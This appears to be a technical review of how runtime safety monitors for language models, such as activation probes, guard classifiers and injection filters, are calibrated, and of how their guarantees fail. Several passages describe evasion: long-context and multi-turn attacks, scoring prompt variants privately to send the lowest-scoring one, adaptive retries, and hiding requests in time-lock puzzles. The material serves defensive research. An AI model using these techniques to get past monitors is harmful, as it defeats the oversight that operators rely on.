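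In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. They then tested the probes on multi-turn conversations, in which harmful intent emerges gradually, and on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with related code. They trained most of the probes without any long prompts. The training data included multi-turn conversations, but the data used to choose thresholds did not.

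| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
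| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over the whole input. A harmful request of 100 tokens is about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely moves the average. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens finds every attack, but a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will score high by chance, and one such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one. This gives a single odd token less influence, while a short harmful passage still stands out.

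Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling-window probe removed most of the failure on long inputs even though it was trained only on short prompts.

The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks even though it had trained on similar conversations. Another probe missed only 5.4% of them but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

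### Tools the monitor has not seen

An agent calls tools with arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. Untrusted text, such as a web page, may reasonably shape the body but should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and uses conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each role on a suspicion score. The score measures how much more an argument resembles the untrusted text than the user's request.

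A single threshold for the whole call can hide failures in a rare argument role. In their data, targets such as recipients and accounts make up about 12% of arguments. If the operator limits violations to 1% of all arguments and every violation falls on a target, the violation rate among targets can reach 1%/0.12, or about 8%.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Its four sets of tools cover banking, office work, Slack and travel. For each of six language models, they held out each set in turn for testing and calibrated on the other three, which gave 24 conditions. They repeated the test over 20 random draws and allowed violations on at most 2% of target arguments.

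| Threshold rule, frozen before the test | Conditions within the 2% limit |
|---|---|
| Conformal threshold for each role | 24 of 24 |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 |
| One fixed threshold for all arguments | 14 of 24 |
| One conformal threshold for the whole call | 12 of 24 |

The highest violation rate for the conformal thresholds by role was 1.5%. One plausible reason is that a recipient in Slack resembles a recipient in an email, while the mix of roles changes between sets of tools.

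Rahman and colleagues describe this as compliance with the limit, not a guarantee, because new tools break exchangeability. For a frozen threshold, they can offer only the usual bound, which adds the total variation distance to the limit. The 24 conditions are not independent, because they share four sets of tools and six models. Even if they were, 24 successes would be consistent with failure in up to about 12% of new conditions.

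The limit covers all target arguments, including unattacked ones, so it is weak when attacks are rare, as is the guarantee of Ai and Ren. Attacks affected 85% to 94% of target arguments in the test data, so the limit was nearly equivalent to a limit on missed attacks. The paper also describes calibrating only on attacked arguments, which avoids this problem.

In the main comparison, which pools all six models, the method interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments, while a simpler rule with a fixed threshold interfered with 6.6%. Agents completed an estimated 9.9% of tasks when the monitor rejected every flagged call, compared with 27.2% under the simpler rule and 35.1% with no defence. Restoring flagged arguments to values from the user's request raised the estimated completion rate to 25.2%.

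### When a new threshold is enough

After the model updates that Shire and Kim studied, the old threshold no longer fit. The false alarm rate rose as high as 15%, while the ranking hardly changed. Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running the stored safe calibration prompts through the updated model, which required no new labels. In the nine comparisons of their first group, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

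Checking AUROC would not have shown the operator that this was needed. Across the probe layers in that group, a rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. A rule that estimated the new false alarm rate from the mean and spread of the stored prompts' new scores flagged 91.8% of these cases and left 89.8% of the others unflagged.

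Rahman and colleagues also made the score fail by removing the attacker's exact wording from the text it compares. Its AUROC for targets fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. With its old threshold, the simpler rule then let through violations on 4.8% of target arguments on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated role thresholds cut the average to 0.04% but interfered with 84% of harmless arguments, so the test has to report both error rates.

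*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) builds a score from the difference between a model's average activations on compliant and violating texts, using few labelled examples. When the researchers pooled 11 datasets and withheld one at a time, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for scores fitted to each dataset. When they carried a threshold meant to catch 95% of violations from one regulatory domain to another, false alarm rates reached 77% to 94%, so each domain needed its own threshold. When they withheld all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, the AUROC fell to 0.55 and 0.48 respectively, close to chance.

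They also changed the written rule while keeping the scenario the same. One guard model that takes a written policy as input cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced the clause with one that permitted the behaviour. A developer whose policies change often could add this test to the others to find guards whose decisions would barely change under a new policy.

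As the sudden jump in detection on Llama-2 suggested, a detector can have a high AUROC and still fail near its threshold. If every attack in a family scores above 92% of safe prompts, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of safe prompts catches no attacks. On Llama-3, one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.918 on the attacks with odd strings but caught only 0.2% of them at a 5% target false-alarm rate. Another had an AUROC of 0.09 on the same attacks, meaning that it usually rated safe prompts as more suspicious than attacks. Accepting more false alarms might make the first detector usable, but the second needs a different score.

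### Choosing the comparison without hindsight

The recalibrated threshold in step 6 is a fair comparison only if the developer sets it on prompts outside the final count. A threshold chosen on the counted prompts can meet the 5% target almost exactly, which makes any frozen threshold look worse than it is.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of hindsight on routers, which choose the model that answers each request. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, and one major benchmark picks that model using the test results. The paper compared the hindsight choice with a model chosen on training data, using 44 models and 393 harmful requests from the HELM Safety benchmark. With random splits, hindsight lowered the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models the router could choose from. With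 whole categories of request withheld, it lowered the rate by 4.5 to 11.3 points.

With categories withheld, the verdict on the router depended on the comparison. The router never beat the hindsight choice, but its median difference from the training-data choice was zero. It also predicted harm less well on withheld categories (AUROC 0.651) than on random splits (0.856). The size of the hindsight advantage is less certain than its direction. With all 44 models, it was 11.3 points when a harmful verdict from either of two judges counted, but 1.2 points under one of the judges alone. Of seven safety datasets chosen by rules fixed in advance, only three met the researchers' criterion for a larger advantage under withheld groups.

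A developer with 100 withheld harmful prompts can set the new threshold on 50 of them and count misses on the other 50. For a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the second smallest score among the first 50. Swapping the halves and averaging the results makes use of all 100. Choosing between scores or trained versions of a probe also requires separate prompts for choosing and measuring. The Gemini researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points, picked the best on validation prompts, and then measured it on others.

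### From a good score to a usable alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists three conditions for a usable threshold: enough independent safe cases to set it, harmful cases that score clearly above safe ones, and calibration cases that resemble those in use. The score failure above corresponds to the second condition and the threshold failure to the third. There can be too few independent safe cases even before any shift occurs.

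The main experiment used AgentDojo with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read a planted instruction, a probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

The main probe instead raised too many false alarms. Its threshold, set on 100 safe calibration cases, was supposed to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate at least this high would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so chance in the choice of calibration cases is an unlikely explanation.

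The average also obscured differences between sets of tools. At the 5% setting, a monitor that used only the visible text had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks. The Slack rate is based on two false alarms in 14 cases, so more Slack cases are needed to establish whether the monitor does worse on them.

In another experiment, with an agent that operates customer-management software, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, but there were only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Limiting the false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 cases, and a 10% limit requires 29. No valid threshold existed, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false alarm rate would appear as zero in a table of results, so developers should report the number of calibration cases beside each rate.

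### Moving a probe to a new model

When a developer replaces the model that a probe reads, the new model's activations may have a different size and meaning, so the old probe may not even run. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each prompt through its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

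1. Run the same few hundred anchor texts through both models and store the activations from all layers.
2. For each new prompt, compute the angle between its activations and those of every anchor. With 600 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 600 numbers, whatever the size of the model.
3. Train the probe on these lists from the old model, freeze it, and apply it to the lists from the new one.

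The new model needs only one pass over the anchors and no labels. For the safety task, the probe predicted whether Llama Guard would classify a model's answer as unsafe. Bakker and Louizos treated each of six models in turn as the new one and used the other five to choose which probe to transfer.

| Dataset | AUROC of a probe trained on the same model | AUROC of a transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
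| BeaverTails | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Toxic-chat | 87.5% | 83.6% |

The transferred probe kept about 81% of the AUROC above chance (50%) on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. The average across all the paper's tasks, which include trivia and maths, was at least 85%. The method can also transfer a probe to a new model and a related dataset at the same time. But transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model would have worked, so a developer still needs some labelled prompts from the new model to check the ranking.

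These figures measure ranking, and a threshold from the old model may not suit the new one. To limit false alarms, the developer can run stored safe prompts through the new model and set the threshold on their scores, as Shire and Kim did after updates. To also limit missed detections, the developer needs harmful cases from the new model, because the new model writes the answers being monitored.

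## What the guarantees are worth against novel and adversarial prompts

Withholding kinds of prompt from calibration tests a monitor only on kinds that the developer has collected. Attackers may use others. In the running example, a threshold that allows for a total variation radius of 0.03 misses about 2% of familiar harmful prompts. Suppose that a share *p* of harmful prompts is now of a new kind that the monitor never catches. The miss rate becomes

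0.02 × (1 − *p*) + *p*.

The monitor's overall miss rate is 4.9% if the new kind makes up 3% of harmful prompts, which is still within the 5% target. The miss rate rises to 11.8% if the new kind makes up 10%, and to 100% if every harmful prompt is of the new kind.

### The attacker chooses the size of the shift

A radius is reasonable when prompts change because users' habits change, since past changes give some idea of the next one. But an attacker can choose both what new kind of prompt to send and how many. If a service receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful and familiar, then 32 prompts of the new kind would raise the miss rate above 5%. One person with a script could send that many in a few minutes. A larger radius doesn't help, because a 5% target becomes vacuous at a radius of 0.05.

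The 5% limit also applies to the average miss rate over everyone who sends harmful prompts. Someone who knows the right trick can get every harmful prompt past the monitor while the overall miss rate is 4.9%.

An ambiguity set allows for some deliberate attacks. Aolaritei and colleagues show that the changes a Lévy–Prokhorov set allows may depend on the original case. The guarantee would therefore still hold if an attacker replaced the 3% of harmful prompts that the monitor catches most easily with prompts it always misses, but it would fail if the attacker replaced 4%.

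As Long and colleagues note, the guarantees for this set hold only on average over calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that an attacker can keep exploiting. The high-probability version of the guarantees makes such a threshold unlikely.

### Repeated attempts

If a monitor misses 5% of harmful prompts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting through at least once. At a 2% miss rate, the chance is still 33%. To keep that chance at 5%, the monitor could miss only 0.26% of harmful prompts. In the toy model, this would mean lowering the threshold to about 0.2, which raises the false alarm rate to 42%.

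Real attempts are not independent, because rewordings of the same request tend to get similar scores. A person whose first attempt fails is therefore more likely to fail again, and the probability of at least one success is below 64%. But a person who learns from each refusal can do better than someone who tries rewordings at random. The guarantee of Skalse and colleagues does not cover such an adaptive adversary. The long-run bound of Gibbs and Candès does, but it limits only the average over time.

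Operators can also act on repeated alarms. If they suspend an account after three, an attacker with a 5% chance of evading the monitor on each attempt gets through before the suspension 14% of the time. But the robust threshold in the toy model flags 17% of safe prompts, so an honest user would reach three alarms after about 18 prompts on average, compared with about 300 at a false alarm rate of 1%. Attackers can also get around suspensions by opening new accounts.

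### New wording with familiar scores

The calculation at the start assumed the worst about the new kind of prompt. But a monitor uses only the score, and a prompt with new wording and a new topic can still score high. For example, requests for help with a scam involving a product launched last week may score the same as older scam requests.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the scores changes when the new case swaps places with a calibration case. The bound does not directly depend on the distance between the texts.

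Even the total variation distance between scores can overstate the loss of coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds that loss by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Leong's detector measured and which is often much smaller. Suppose the monitor in the toy model starts rounding its scores to two decimal places. The total variation distance between the old and new scores is 1, the largest possible, because almost none of the old scores had only two decimal places. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is about 0.002, and the miss rate can change by no more than that.

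The table shows how the running example's miss rate depends on the share of the new kind and on how often the monitor misses it.

| Share of harmful prompts that are of the new kind | Monitor misses 2% of the new kind | Misses 10% | Misses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 2% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

In the first column, the monitor keeps its 5% guarantee even if every harmful prompt is new. The tests by Rahman and colleagues may be an example, since their thresholds stayed within the limit on tool sets not used for calibration.

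The reply works when people write prompts without regard to the score, but not when an attacker picks prompts because they score low. Some guard models are free to download, so an attacker can write many versions of a request, score them privately and send only the lowest-scoring one. If each version has an independent 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, 228 versions give a 99% chance that at least one does. The operator then sees one prompt that raises no alarm, so a rule based on repeated alarms doesn't help.

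If every attacker does this, all harmful prompts score below the threshold and the miss rate rises from 2% to 100%, although the prompts' wording may look ordinary. An attacker who cannot see the scores can still learn from whether each attempt raises an alarm, though this is slower and easier to notice. The network-traffic detector described earlier lost coverage to an attacker who could query its scores.

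### Other things a guarantee can cover

Robust calibration covers every distribution within a set radius of the calibration distribution. Researchers have also proved or estimated limits for other sets of cases, and an attacker can get around each in a different way.

| What the guarantee or estimate covers | What it limits or measures | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Every distribution within a radius | The average miss rate | Send more prompts of a new kind than the radius allows |
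| Small edits of one prompt | The share of random edits that change the verdict | Search for an edit that changes it, or rewrite the whole prompt |
| A region of a classifier's internal space | The lowest score in that region | Write a prompt that falls outside it |
| Every possible prompt | The probability of each unwanted output | Ask for harmful text that resembles permitted text |

### Small edits of one prompt

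Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, estimate how often small random edits change a classifier's verdict. They create up to 1,000 versions of each sentence by replacing some words with similar ones, and record the classifier's confidence in the runner-up label for each version. They then fit a normal curve to these numbers, transforming them first if necessary, and use it to calculate the probability that the verdict stays the same.

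On networks small enough for an exact method, the estimates were within one percentage point of the exact answer. Levy and colleagues then tested two versions of a BERT classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, but no safety monitor. The label stayed the same under 97.18% of edits for one version and 96.60% for the other.

The estimate relies on a normal distribution, which fitted the numbers for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. It did not fit for typing errors, even after the transformation, so the method's statistical guarantee did not apply to them. The estimate was still close, at 94.44% compared with the 94.61% the researchers found by trying every possible typing error.

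These figures describe accidental edits better than deliberate attacks. Levy and colleagues compare the edits to scratches on a camera lens. If a verdict survives 97% of edits, about 30 in 1,000 change it, and an attacker needs only one. Twenty random edits would include at least one that changes the verdict with probability 46%.

A developer could rule out an attack only by proving that no edit changes the verdict. Exact verification of this kind is NP-complete, so every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. The exact method that Levy and colleagues used for comparison did not finish within 24 hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons. A proof would also cover only the chosen kind of edit, so an attacker could still translate the request or rewrite it from scratch.

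### A region inside the classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid having to define a small edit to a prompt by working with the classifier's internal numbers. A typical classifier turns each prompt into a list of numbers. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers ran 10,000 harmful examples through a classifier and drew a tight box around the resulting lists of numbers. The lowest score in the box is at the corner that takes the low end of each number's range if its weight is positive and the high end if its weight is negative. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, which gives a score of 0.5. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box,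 including points that no tested prompt has reached.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and none passed. Every box the researchers drew contained points that the classifier would let through, even for the Llama classifier, which had caught all 100 harmful test prompts and flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones. Dividing the examples into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster did not help.

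A point in the box need not correspond to any prompt, and the researchers cannot turn a point back into text. Some of the failures are real, because some of the harmful examples used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. But a box that contains one missed example always fails, however well the classifier does on the others. Failing this test therefore shows that the classifier is imperfect, which ordinary testing would also show, and is little evidence of how easily an attacker could get past it.

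A less strict version replaces the box with a probability distribution fitted to the harmful examples and calculates the share of that distribution above the threshold. At the threshold with the best balance of errors, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

Both versions are weakest on new kinds of prompt. The region comes from known harmful examples, and Kezins and colleagues point out that a category of harm missing from those examples gets no certificate. Their examples were all toxic text, so requests for help with weapons were not covered. Even for toxic text, the single box for Llama contained only 23% of held-out harmful examples. They also verified only the last layer, so a reworded prompt could still produce quite different internal numbers.

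In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's activations as it writes to keep them inside a region that a classifier has learned to treat as safe. This approach has the same weakness, since they state that their guarantee depends on whether the learned region captures the intended safety property.

### Every possible prompt

To get a limit that holds for every prompt, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, check the answer with a second model that never sees the prompt. They have in mind a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. They train a small guide model, *G*, only on text about that subject. For each prompt *x*, the system then does the following:

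1. The main model, *L*, writes an answer *y* of *N* tokens.
2. The system compares *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that the main model gave this answer, with *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide gives it.
3. If log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*)) is at most *kN*, where *k* is a chosen limit per token, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the main model tries again.
4. After *T* failed tries, the system declines to answer.

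This is a runtime monitor whose suspicion score is the log ratio per token and whose threshold is *k*. The bound follows directly from the rule. The system can return *y* in a given round only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), so the probability of returning it in that round is no higher than this. Over *T* rounds,

P(the system returns *y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise it by rewording the prompt. Suppose *k* is 5, *T* is 1, and the guide gives a 50-token off-topic answer an average probability of 2⁻⁸ per token. The limit is then 2^(250 − 400), or less than 10⁻⁴⁵. For a five-token off-topic answer with the same probability per token, it is about 1 in 33,000. If the guide gives an on-topic answer a probability of 2⁻⁴ per token, the limit is above 1 and so has no effect.

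Repeated attempts help an adversary little against such a limit. If the limit for an answer is 1 in 100,000 per attempt, the chance of getting that answer in 20 attempts is at most 1 in 5,000, even if the adversary adapts each prompt to the earlier responses.

The system also rejects good answers. Emde and colleagues tested a medical chatbot built on Llama-3-8B, using general-knowledge questions and answers as the off-topic examples. To limit the probability of each off-topic answer to 1 in 100,000, the system had to reject 15% of on-topic ones. They also measured how often the model got a question right on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, and the system accepted the correct answer. This share fell from 73.4% without the check to 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

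The bound applies to each answer separately. Attackers usually don't care about exact wording, so the relevant figure is the total probability of all the answers that would serve their purpose. If ten billion phrasings each had a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, their total probability could be as high as 1. Most phrasings probably have far lower bounds, but Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing them all is intractable and instead report the highest bound over a finite set of off-topic answers.

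Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with 10 requests per second that tolerates one forbidden answer a year could set the limit at about 10⁻⁹. That limit applies to each answer separately, so if 1,000 different forbidden answers each had it, the service could return one of them about 300 times a year.

The guide also checks whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is safe. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The system might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower, because the guide evaluates only the answer. They also expect that the guide often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could give dangerous medical advice that the guide accepts. A general-purpose assistant may discuss almost any subject, so its guide would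 have to give low probabilities to harmful text on all of them.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, argue that the certificate's quality depends on the guide's, and that a guide trained from scratch on little data generalises poorly. They instead fine-tune a pretrained model with broad knowledge to separate on-topic from off-topic answers. Two of their versions rejected off-topic answers more reliably and gave tighter bounds than the original method. The proof requires only that the guide ignore the prompt, so the bound still holds with a poor guide, though it is too high to be useful.

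### Agreement between several models

A bound for every prompt can also cover whole sets of answers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine *k* models, at least *s* of which the operator assumes to be safe without knowing which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, samples an answer from it and calculates the probability that every model gives to this answer. It accepts the answer with probability

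(average of the *s* smallest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after *R* rounds, it declines to answer.

Suppose *s* is 2 and three models give an answer probabilities of 0.08, 0.001 and 0.001. The algorithm accepts the answer only about 3.7% of the time, because one model is far more likely to write it than the other two. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every prompt and every set of unsafe answers, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models, so nobody has to define or list the unsafe answers. If *R* is 10 and the *s* safest models give an unsafe answer to a certain prompt 0.1% of the time on average, the algorithm gives one at most 1% of the time.

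But the limit depends on how the safest models respond to that prompt. Kalai and colleagues say the method may be more useful against backdoors than jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once. If a jailbreak makes every model give an unsafe answer half the time, the limit is useless. The algorithm also often declines to answer when the models give very different probabilities to the same text, as even harmless language models tend to do. The experiments used artificial distributions and image generation, so they do not show how often a chatbot would decline.

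### Prompts that no fast filter can catch

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models have no efficient prompt filter, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long computation that extra processors cannot speed up. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

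For any source of varied, innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a method of writing harmful prompts that look like those from the source. Each harmful prompt hides its request in a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

This means that any score a fast filter can compute has almost the same distribution on the disguised prompts as on the innocent ones. Whatever the threshold, the monitor flags both at nearly the same rate. If it flags 17% of the innocent prompts, it catches about 17% of the disguised ones and misses 83%. To miss only 5%, it has to flag about 95% of the innocent prompts. Arguing that only the scores matter doesn't help here, because the scores of the harmful prompts have shifted to nearly match those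 of the safe ones.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the attacker has the model's public key, then no polynomial-time filter can detect the disguised prompts, even one with more computing time than the model.

They prove a similar result for filters that check the answer. For any model, they construct another with a similar running time, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the new model's harmful answers from the original model's. The result applies when harm is hard to see in the text. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. A disguised prompt that leads to plain instructions for a crime may therefore get past a prompt filter but still be caught by an output filter.

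The theorems show that some models have no efficient filter, but not whether any particular model is one of them. The model in the proof looks for hidden messages and carries them out. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a deployed model is to behave this way. The proof also gives no miss rate for any existing monitor, though an operator can still measure one on known attacks.

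The main theorem also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. A monitor with as much computing time as the model could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that a filter this powerful would itself need to be aligned, and that an operator who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. Such a filter would also use a lot of compute, whereas operators choose small classifiers and probes because they use little.

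The filters in these theorems also have no access to the model's internal states while it runs. *Llama Guard* and other separate classifiers lack this access too, but activation probes have it. By the time a probe reads the later activations, the model may already have solved the puzzle, and the hidden request may be visible in them. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues for monitoring internal states, because separate guard models miss rich information about what happens inside the model.

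The theorems do not show that a probe would succeed. The model could represent the hidden request in a form that a probe trained on ordinary prompts does not detect, much as the linear probe on Gemini missed attacks hidden in long inputs. A probe also needs a threshold, and an attacker who learns which prompts score below it can evade the probe, as with any other monitor.
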